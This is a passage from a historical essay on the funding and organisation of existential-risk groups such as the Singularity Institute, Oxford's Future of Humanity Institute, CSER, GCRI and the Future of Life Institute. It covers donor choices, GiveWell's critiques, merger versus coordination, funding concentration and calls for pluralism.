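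The theft was more serious. The institute reported that $118,803 was stolen in 2009, nearly a fifth of that year's revenue. A commenter on the findings said it had pressed criminal charges and given board members online access to its accounts so they could watch for unusual activity. One reader found it embarrassing that a group devoted to protecting humanity had not protected itself from such an ordinary danger. Another worried that someone could steal dangerous AI code just as easily, and wanted security as strict as that of laboratories handling the deadliest germs. Others replied that Yudkowsky's AI work was separate from the institute's other activities and that he was, if anything, too secretive about it.

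The theft is good evidence that the institute's financial controls were weak, but very weak evidence about whether it was right about AI. It still mattered to donors, who needed some confidence that an additional donation would be spent on the institute's work.

The reader called the institute's spending "highly efficient" and decided to give more than originally pledged. Tax filings support little of that judgement, because they show what a charity paid for but not whether its research was any good. The reader acknowledged that the filings "can only tell us so much", and suggested asking staff which projects they would start immediately if they had more money.

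### What the next donation would buy

According to Sotala's readers, $200,000 would pay for a two-year post for a junior researcher at Oxford, including salary, benefits, office space, support and travel. It was uncertain what that person would study. Carl Shulman estimated that one in every two or three people Oxford hired was about as useful as Sandberg or the philosopher Toby Ord. On that estimate, two years of work by someone that useful cost between $400,000 and $600,000.

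One reader pointed to Eric Mandelbaum, a former researcher at the institute, who had written about John Locke's answer to an old puzzle in the philosophy of mind. Mandelbaum had beaten more than 170 applicants for his post, but good philosophers who wanted to work on extinction were harder to find. Bostrom was more optimistic and thought a high fraction of unrestricted money would go to research that the Singularity Institute's supporters would value. But he described an awkward choice between weaker candidates who already worked on the subject and slightly stronger ones who might drift away from it.

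Americans also faced a practical obstacle. One would-be donor found that only people in Britain could give to Oxford directly. From the United States, the money had to go through another organisation with a written request to pass it on, and the donor was not confident that it would arrive.

The Singularity Institute paid its staff much less. Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, interviewed several of them in February 2011. They reported salaries of $36,000 for Anna Salamon, who was working to publish the group's ideas in academic journals, about $50,000 for the chief operating officer, $60,000 for Michael Vassar and $80,000 for Yudkowsky. The $200,000 that paid for one researcher at Oxford for two years would have covered Salamon's salary for more than five. But the staff told Karnofsky they had no immediate plans for more funding. They were spending about $500,000 a year and had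 brought in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, $250,000 of it from Thiel.

They were considering some possible uses for extra money, including better living and working space. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition. This would have been a way to show good judgement, but it had little to do with AI. Much later, a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year.

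Oxford was therefore the safer choice for an ordinary donor in early 2011, mainly because it had a definite use for the money and less because of its higher citation count. In January 2012 Karnofsky noted on GiveWell's blog that people at the Singularity Institute had since implied that they did have room for more funding, but had shown no interest in giving him details.

### GiveWell's doubts in 2010 and 2011

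In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI involved enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors. He was bothered that most arguments for giving to existential risk groups would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the project or the people running it. He preferred projects that expected some results fairly soon, because experience could correct them.

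He also worried about "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle in which a stranger asks for your money and promises an enormous reward in return. Even if the stranger is almost certainly lying, a large enough reward makes the expected value of paying positive, so it seems you should pay.

Nick Beckstead, who was sympathetic to work on existential risk, replied that small probabilities alone do not make something a mugging. A single vote in an American swing state has perhaps a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, but nobody thinks voters are being mugged. He added that someone who can't give an exact probability can often still give a minimum.

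Karnofsky agreed that small probabilities can matter, and would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. But he was not comfortable setting any minimum for the chance that the Singularity Institute would succeed. Beckstead's method can set a minimum for the danger, but not for how much a donation would reduce it.

Since he couldn't measure success, Karnofsky looked for evidence about the team. In the 2011 interview he asked for "impressive" achievements, meaning things many people have attempted and few have managed, such as patents, publications or commercially successful inventions. If the staff had rare insight, he argued, they should be able to use some of it to write a better program for translation or speech recognition, which would bring in money and prestige and also test their abilities.

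The staff agreed that they needed to prove themselves and said they were trying to publish in academic journals. They explained that they had often changed direction, for example when Yudkowsky abandoned the Flare programming language. They were much less keen on selling inventions, because anything useful for building general AI might help someone build an unfriendly AI.

Karnofsky put the same question to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the institute's donors. In their edited exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), they disagreed about whether commercial products were a fair test. Tallinn compared the institute's work to looking for a cure for a terminal disease, and saw no reason the cure should also have to be useful for something else. As a programmer, he vouched for the staff's intelligence and grasp of the problem. He also thought they had enough money for what they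 were doing, though he wanted them to think about how to expand the search for answers.

Tallinn said it was as though they were trying to defuse a bomb. Dario Amodei, who joined the call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, replied that the bomb might not exist or might look very different, and that trying to defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky thought people might know too little about bombs for their suggestions to help the bomb squad.

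Tallinn was right that a cure doesn't need a commercial by-product, but Karnofsky's point was slightly different. He wanted a way for someone who could not judge the research to find out whether the researchers were any good. A donor without Tallinn's technical knowledge had to rely on Tallinn's word or on results that outsiders could recognise.

### Karnofsky's criticism of 2012 and the replies

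In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long criticism on Less Wrong, where the institute's supporters were most likely to read it. He stressed that the specific arguments were his own, although GiveWell as a whole declined to recommend the institute. He had three main objections to its case:

- **Friendly AI would still be extremely dangerous.** Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.
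- **AI could be a tool.** A program such as Google Maps calculates the best route and displays it, but leaves the driving to the user. An "agent" would carry out the plan itself. He thought tools were much safer, and that the institute had ignored them.
- **The institute's scenario was too specific.** Better tools might change the world so much that any theory from 2012 would be useless by the time it mattered. He put the chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant above 90 per cent.

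He admitted he had no tight argument for the first of these figures, and he gave little more support for the second. If he was right, extra money would probably achieve nothing and might do harm.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that calling a program a tool does not make the mathematics much easier to get right. A reader who managed computer systems replied more concretely that whenever one of their programs answered a question reliably, the next step was to let it act on the answer without asking. People may therefore turn tools into agents to save themselves work, although that doesn't show that a theory of Friendliness would help when they do.

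The rest of Karnofsky's criticism concerned the organisation. He thought it published little for the size of its staff, who seemed to spend more time on Less Wrong and rationality training than on AI. They claimed unusual insight into clear thinking but had no successes to show for it. He also compared the theft with the 2009 budget of $541,080; it came to about 22 per cent. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which they could make grants later. He believed withholding money would give the institute a reason to improve, but he did not think it should have no funding at all.

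After reading a draft, Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this strongly in the institute's favour. In a later, fuller reply, Muehlhauser accepted that researchers should test themselves where they could, but pointed out that nobody gets quick feedback on a forecast about the next thirty years.

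Muehlhauser's claim that the recent improvements in management could not have happened without more money was more doubtful. Commenters pointed out that many of them cost very little, and that the institute had earlier found money for Goertzel's research and for flats in Berkeley. One called the changes standard advice from a beginner's guide to running a charity. Muehlhauser's own account supports the commenters. He had solved almost every problem by reading what experts recommended, asking people who had already solved it, and doing what they said. When he telephoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

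Yudkowsky gave a different reason for valuing the earlier donations. He had known that he could not run the organisation, and the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded. The donations, he said, kept it going long enough to hire Muehlhauser and let it risk keeping him on before anyone knew he would become executive director. This is a more convincing case for the money, though no donor in 2009 could have predicted that outcome. It also means that a donor in 2012 would be paying for different management from that in place during Sotala's three years.

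Muehlhauser also said the staff had done so little research on Friendly AI because a proper team would need exceptional mathematicians and at least a few million dollars a year, so they had first tried to build a movement that could supply both. This meant the institute could use far more money than its staff had described in early 2011. But its revenue in 2009 was $628,000, so whether a donation of $1,000 helped to create such a team depended mostly on whether other people gave several million more.

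## One organisation or several

If a gift of $1,000 achieved much only when other people gave millions, a donor might well ask why several tiny groups were competing for the money. But "a single body" can mean three different things, and a good argument for one may be useless for another:

- **Merger:** the existing groups become one organisation, with one director and one budget.
- **Coordination:** the groups stay separate, but a new body keeps track of who is doing what and perhaps speaks for all of them.
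- **Concentrated giving:** donors put all their money into one group and leave the others to find support elsewhere.

People can consistently combine different views on whether existential risk organisations should merge, whether they should coordinate, and which of them to fund. Suppose Ann, Ben and Dora are considering the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Singularity Institute and the B612 Foundation in 2008. Ann wants the Oxford institute and the Singularity Institute to merge because both write about AI. She sees no need for a coordinating body, since philosophers and asteroid engineers have little to coordinate, and she donates to both B612 and the Oxford institute. Ben wants all three groups to stay independent but share a part-time secretary, who would list their projects and arrange joint meetings with ministers. He donates to all three. Dora gives all of her $1,000 to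 the Singularity Institute because she thinks it will do the most good there, but she would be sorry to see the other groups close or merge.

None of the arguments for merging the organisations requires a comprehensive body. A merged organisation could work on only one risk. An organisation can also be comprehensive without being the only one in the field, as the Lifeboat Foundation was, with a programme for nearly every risk.

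### What a merger would have saved

In 2008 there was little duplicated work for a merger to remove. Only B612 worked on asteroids, only Phoenix and Treder worked on molecular manufacturing, and much of Oxford's effort went into human enhancement. The main overlap was in AI, where so few people worked that a second opinion was worth more than the extra salary. A merged institute might have come under some pressure to settle arguments such as Hanson's with Yudkowsky by adopting an official view.

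Shared fixed costs are a better argument for merging. Every charity needs accounts, tax filings, a board and somebody to raise money. Suppose three groups each spend $500,000, including $100,000 on these, and a merged group would need only $150,000 for them. Merging would free $150,000, or 10 per cent of the groups' total spending. Proper financial controls might also have prevented the 2009 theft from the Singularity Institute.

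But groups can share these costs without merging. Barrett and colleagues explain on the website of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) that the institute is legally a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a "fiscal sponsor". This is an established charity that lets smaller projects use its tax status, so donors can deduct their gifts. Joining a large institution does not always reduce paperwork, as the 308 emails about one small grant at Oxford show.

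Officials have little time, so it may help if they hear from one delegation instead of six. At the policy workshop at Oxford in July 2008, people from several groups put together one list of recommendations in a single day. The list left out AI, although Yudkowsky was there. The reason isn't recorded, but joint lists tend to contain what most participants can accept, so a minority with an unusual worry may do better to present it separately.

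A merger would also spare donors from comparing the groups. The director would make that comparison instead, and a donor who disagreed would have no other organisation to fund.

### Shared errors and points of failure

Suppose three independent groups each have a 30 per cent chance of misjudging an important question, such as how suddenly AI will advance. The chance that all three get it wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if one director, equally likely to be wrong, decides for everybody.

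Real groups are somewhere in between, because their members read the same papers and talk to one another. If the three groups all copy one source half the time and think for themselves the other half, the chance that all three are wrong is about 16 per cent. People at Oxford and the Singularity Institute had shared mailing lists, friends and donors for years, so there were probably fewer independent opinions than organisations in 2008.

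An organisation can also fail for reasons unrelated to its ideas. When Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, researchers in Cambridge and California carried on. If everyone in the field had worked at Oxford, one faculty's hiring freeze in 2020 would have stopped all recruitment.

But small groups are also fragile, since losing one or two people can cripple them. Having several groups makes it more likely that at least one survives, but a surviving group with a single employee may not be much use. This is a decent argument for two or three groups of reasonable size over a dozen tiny ones.

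### Oxford and the Singularity Institute as complements

In the discussion that followed Sotala's 2011 comparison, Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute called the two main groups "quite nicely complementary". He thought a university institute could bring the subject credibility, money, peer-reviewed papers, Oxford University Press books and media invitations, while the Singularity Institute was freer to do "weird things" that attracted new people, such as Less Wrong and a Harry Potter story. He also mentioned the Singularity Institute's behind-the-scenes work with Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, which advise people on doing good through their donations and careers.

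Muehlhauser was not neutral, and he said he was glad to work for the more flexible of the two organisations. But he also said he knew of no other philosophy research institute that had published so much original and important work in so short a time as Oxford's. Two examples support his main point. Oxford would not have paid anyone to write Harry Potter fan fiction, and a university press would have been less likely to accept a collection on global catastrophes from a charity that few academics had heard of.

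A reader noticed that the Singularity Institute, which had started with existential risk, was now seeking the academic respect that Oxford already had when it moved towards the subject. The institute already planned to spin off its rationality training as a separate college, so the reader suggested that it also hand its general work on existential risk to Oxford. The college would send promising researchers to a joint project on existential risk, and promising mathematicians to the Singularity Institute to work on Friendly AI. The institute's own researchers could still contribute to papers on existential risk and publish in journals without spending much time on it.

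The reader called the idea "fanciful", but it was more sensible than a merger because it gave each group the work it did best. Part of it came true, as the rationality training became a separate organisation in 2012 and the Singularity Institute concentrated on mathematics. The Institute's general work never formally moved, perhaps because there was so little of it. Later events also support the reader's decision to leave the AI research where it was, since at Oxford it would have been subject to the 2020 freeze.

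The case for a coordinating body was weak at this time. In January 2012, somebody asked how the growing number of groups would coordinate and was told that Oxford and the Singularity Institute already did so quite a bit. A few dozen people who knew one another could manage with email, but this worked less well for anyone outside the circle. Turchin later complained that small groups courted the big two and ignored each other, which suggests that the outsiders had the most to gain from a coordinator.

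### Whether a donor should split a gift

The person who asked about coordination also asked where to donate, and half expected to hear that it didn't matter yet. The respondent guessed that either of the two main groups would be best, because the others did not exist yet or had little track record, but did not say whether to give to both.

Suppose the next $1,000 does 10 units of good at group A and 9 at group B, and each figure falls by one unit for every $100,000 the group receives. A donor with $1,000 should give it all to A, since the gift lowers A's figure by only a hundredth of a unit. A donor with $300,000 should give $200,000 to A and $100,000 to B, because the next $1,000 would then do 8 units of good at either group.

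Uncertainty about whether group A or group B is better gives a small donor little reason to split a donation. People spread their savings over several investments because losing everything would ruin them, but humanity's prospects do not depend on one person's $1,000, and other donors already fund B. A small donor who thinks A is only slightly more likely to be the better group should still give everything to A, unless backing the wrong group would be especially bad for that cause.

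The groups were small, though. In early 2011 the Singularity Institute was spending about $500,000 a year, so a gift of $100,000 would have been a fifth of its budget. Even a donor too small to affect a large charity could easily have had a reason to split a gift among groups this small.

Donors who reason alike can also give too much to one organisation. If 300 people with $1,000 each read the same comparison, they will all give to A, which then receives $300,000 when $200,000 would have been better. They should find out what others have given before they choose. If they can't, each could roll a die and give to B on a five or a six, which would send about a third of the money to B.

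Donors can also let a fund choose for them. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, runs a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. In 2025 the fund made grants for diplomatic channels, research and better capacity to reduce risks. Its donors spread their money over many projects but rely on the judgement of the same few managers.

### Four new groups, 2011 to 2014

Nobody merged the field. Instead, it gained four organisations in about three years.

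| Organisation | Founded | Founders | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2011 | Seth Baum and Tony Barrett | All global catastrophic risks and the links between them |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn | Extinction-level threats, especially from technology |
| Global Challenges Foundation, Stockholm | 2012 | László Szombatfalvy | Global catastrophic risks and the international governance to handle them |
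| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Max Tegmark, Tallinn and three others | Powerful technologies, above all AI |

**The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.** Baum and Barrett met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional body for risk researchers. They wanted to find solutions that work across different risks, and Baum thinks specialists can make one risk worse while reducing another. He gives the example of using nuclear explosives to deflect an asteroid. This might protect the Earth from a collision, but a programme to keep the explosives ready might also make violent conflict more likely. Baum published a study of this trade-off in 2019.

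The institute never had more than five core members. Barrett left for a post at the US Department of Homeland Security in late 2024, leaving Baum as the only core member. In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum wrote that they had considered disbanding the institute. He took full responsibility for its small size, though he also described an environment "more interested in targeted work on specific risks". He decided to continue because he still saw a need for an independent body that compares the risks and looks for connections between them.

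Baum has continued to publish, including an August 2026 report with four colleagues on how armed forces both increase and reduce catastrophic risk. He has also written about AI, and thinks language models are unlikely to take over soon, though he sees some worrying uncertainty. One person with occasional collaborators can do useful studies like these, but can hardly monitor every risk.

The Cambridge centre (CSER) is much healthier. It has held more than thirty workshops, and its staff helped set up a group of British MPs and peers concerned with future generations. In November 2023 it joined two centres for the study of AI in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (CSER, 2023) describes the institute as a way to integrate different disciplines. This arrangement falls between a merger and coordination, because the centre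 shares an institute but keeps its own name and director.

S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who studies nuclear war, became the centre's director in March 2025, according to *Sonja Amadae*, a staff profile from the Institute for Technology and Humanity. In May 2026 the centre launched a free online textbook and course on nuclear weapons, which the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* presents as a response to a possible new arms race. The centre was also recruiting another assistant professor to start by September 2026. It teaches a master's degree in global risk and resilience, whereas Oxford's institute was never able to offer students such a conventional programme. A popular degree gives a university a reason to keep a centre open.

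**The Global Challenges Foundation** has its own money, about 500 million kronor from the Swedish-Hungarian investor Szombatfalvy, who gave it roughly half his fortune. In 2016 it announced a competition with $5 million in prizes for new models of global governance. Its latest annual survey, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* by Rockström, Denton and colleagues (2025), covers climate change, the collapse of biodiversity, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decisions, and asteroids. The contributors all call for better global governance. The survey's focus on military uses of AI, when MIRI mainly fears a machine that nobody can control, is evidence that having several groups brings in different priorities.

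**The Future of Life Institute** is the largest of the four. It spent $17.4 million in 2024, including $8.4 million on running its grant programmes, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. Its 22 staff, not counting the board, campaigned for European and Californian laws on AI, worked towards a treaty on autonomous weapons, and organised a panel to rate the safety practices of six AI companies. The institute also supported an open letter on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and gave $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists to study how AI affects other global dangers. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

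A broad remit therefore did not guarantee a broad programme or an adequate budget. The institute that concentrated on AI grew large, while the one that tried hardest to cover all the risks shrank to one person. Baum's management may be part of the reason, as he says, but donors' preference for specific risks probably mattered too.

### The same few funders

By the mid-2010s donors had more organisations to choose from than in 2008, but many of these depended on the same people. Tallinn gave money to the Singularity Institute and Lifeboat before he helped found the Cambridge centre and joined the board of the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk supported both the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute. The groups also funded each other. The Future of Life Institute gave Cambridge $1 million, part of which paid for a five-year post from July 2023 for the centre's previous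 director, Matthew Connelly. According to the grant summary in the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*, the centre could not have recruited him without this support.

Open Philanthropy was far more important than any of these donors. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) added up the grants listed in Open Philanthropy's database on 1 December 2021. About $196 million had gone to work on potential risks from AI, not all of it on existential risk, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemics, and $37 million to global catastrophic risk. If these categories do not overlap, AI received 59 per cent of the total and the general category only 11 per cent. Open Philanthropy had also given $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington.

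So concentration returned, this time in funding. One large funder can make the same mistake in twenty organisations at once, and researchers who expect to apply to that funder have a reason not to annoy it. Concentrated funding can also disappear suddenly. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had promised large sums to work on existential risk, but his fund disappeared within days when the exchange collapsed in November 2022.

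A large funder also has advantages. Open Philanthropy's staff compared the risks more thoroughly than any of the groups had in 2008, and they had the money to act on their conclusions. They funded work on several dangers and competing approaches to AI. The field would probably have been much smaller without them, and it is not obvious that a small field with many modest donors would have been better than a large one with a dominant donor.

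The way a funder gives matters as well as the amount. The Future of Life Institute's income in 2024 was only about $85,000, enough to cover about half of one per cent of its spending. The rest came from its endowment, part of which Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave without conditions in 2021. The endowment makes the institute unusually independent, because it can ignore every donor, including Buterin. But it also means that if the institute's work got worse, no donor could force a change by withdrawing support.

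### Cremer and Kemp's case for more variety

Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, who worked at the Cambridge centre, criticised their own field, arguing that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated it. By this they meant transhumanism combined with total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very distant future).

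Someone who holds all three will see an existential catastrophe mainly as the loss of an enormous amount of future value, and may be less concerned with whether people die. Bostrom's claim that a pleasant world could be a disaster if it never became posthuman rests on this view. Cremer and Kemp objected that most people do not share these values, though the field claims to speak for all of humanity. They also thought the approach suited the interests of wealthy elites, some of whom were adding to the risks.

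Cremer and Kemp's argument was about safety as well as fairness. Someone who believes that nearly all possible value is at stake may be tempted to support extreme measures, such as very intrusive surveillance, which could also be dangerous. They therefore listed the risks of exceptional responses among the problems that researchers need to study. They wanted more varied definitions, methods and people, and more democratic ways of deciding which risks are acceptable.

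In a 2021 forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that she and her co-author had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. One disagreement was over whether effective altruist funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. The post is good evidence that people in the field feared the funders' reaction, which could itself discourage criticism, but it is not good evidence that any funder punished the pair.

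One reader of the post saw no big problem with longtermists being so common in this field, because people with other moral views dominated many other fields, and everyone benefits if communities specialise. This argument works well for research that outsiders can ignore, but it is less convincing when the research leads to policies on surveillance or AI that affect everybody.

Another reader argued that you can reach similar conclusions without all three beliefs, as long as you think that the future may contain much more value than the present and that we have a duty to protect it. For many dangers, such as an engineered plague, you need even less. The disagreement matters more when a donor has to choose between preventing a million deaths for certain and slightly reducing the chance of extinction.

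One reader, who had worked on existential risk for five or six years, had never been drawn to transhumanism or strong longtermism. They had come from patient safety and public health, and saw extinction as the extreme case of ordinary risk. They therefore doubted that the techno-utopian approach was as dominant as Cremer and Kemp said, but agreed with the call for more varied methods. Other readers disputed Cremer and Kemp's examples, and one had regularly seen people in the community propose stopping or regulating AI.

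Cremer also proposed reforms to how effective altruists make decisions, including decisions about money. The podcast Critiques of EA (2023) links to a reply with the objection in its title: "The EA community does not own its donors' money". Donors are free to decide alone what to fund, but they may decide better after hearing from people who do not depend on the money.

The critics had some success. Researchers from several institutions met in May 2023 at a workshop on pluralism that the Oxford and Cambridge institutes had organised. They wrote in their *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023) that the field was not yet plural enough. Barrett and colleagues at GCRI also want a wider range of disciplines, political views, countries and ethical positions. Adding organisations would not by itself provide this range, because institutes with the same donor and the same reading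 list would agree about as often as departments of a single institute.

### What the Oxford workshop asked of governments

The participants in the workshop of 21 July 2008 made several requests to the British government, but a single office was not among them. Besides the proposals on uranium, biotechnology, simultaneous disasters and forecasting, Tickell records two others. The participants wanted the government to give more attention to the most severe catastrophes that could happen in 10 to 50 years, and to fund research on what to do about them soon. They also wanted it to ensure that two bills, one on climate change and one on water and food, gave investors a more stable market for measures to adapt to disasters.

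Some of the advice was very specific. William Potter, who directed a centre on nuclear proliferation in California, said there were about 1,700 tonnes of highly enriched uranium worldwide, and that civilian users could nearly always switch to uranium unsuitable for simple bombs. He called Britain "unacceptably silent" on this. A new office for catastrophes in general would not have helped much here, because diplomats could already have raised the issue at the relevant existing meetings.

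Britain had something like a coordinating body in the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which John Tesh described. Ministers had set it up in 2001 after an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, a fuel strike and severe floods. Its staff of about 50 in London drew together the government's work on emergencies of every kind. It was about to publish a National Risk Register, for which about 100 people across government had agreed on the likelihood and impact of various dangers over the next five years.

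One participant objected that some of the greatest risks might not appear for 15 years or more, although preparation had to start now. Tesh replied that the secretariat could look further ahead, but that five years was enough to anticipate most common risks in time. Both were right, but a disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening in a century has only about a 0.05 per cent chance in five years, so it will look negligible next to floods and strikes on any five-year list. Hanson made the related point that emergency services can handle an ordinary emergency, but a catastrophe requires much of the population to be ready.

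It is not clear that any state has since made one office responsible for catastrophic risks as a class. The British government announced £10 million for research on extreme risks in November 2023, according to CSER, but this funding created no new authority. The United States went a little further. Its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk, and to report to Congress every ten years. Responsibility for acting on these risks, however, remains divided between many agencies.

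Baum now doubts that advising officials is enough. In a July 2026 note, he wrote that experts like him had usually offered politically neutral advice directly to governments. This left out ordinary citizens and built no public pressure for times when officials went wrong. He would rather help people organise, as they did for nuclear arms control in the 1980s. He admits that citizens can also campaign for the wrong thing, and gives opposition to nuclear power as an example.
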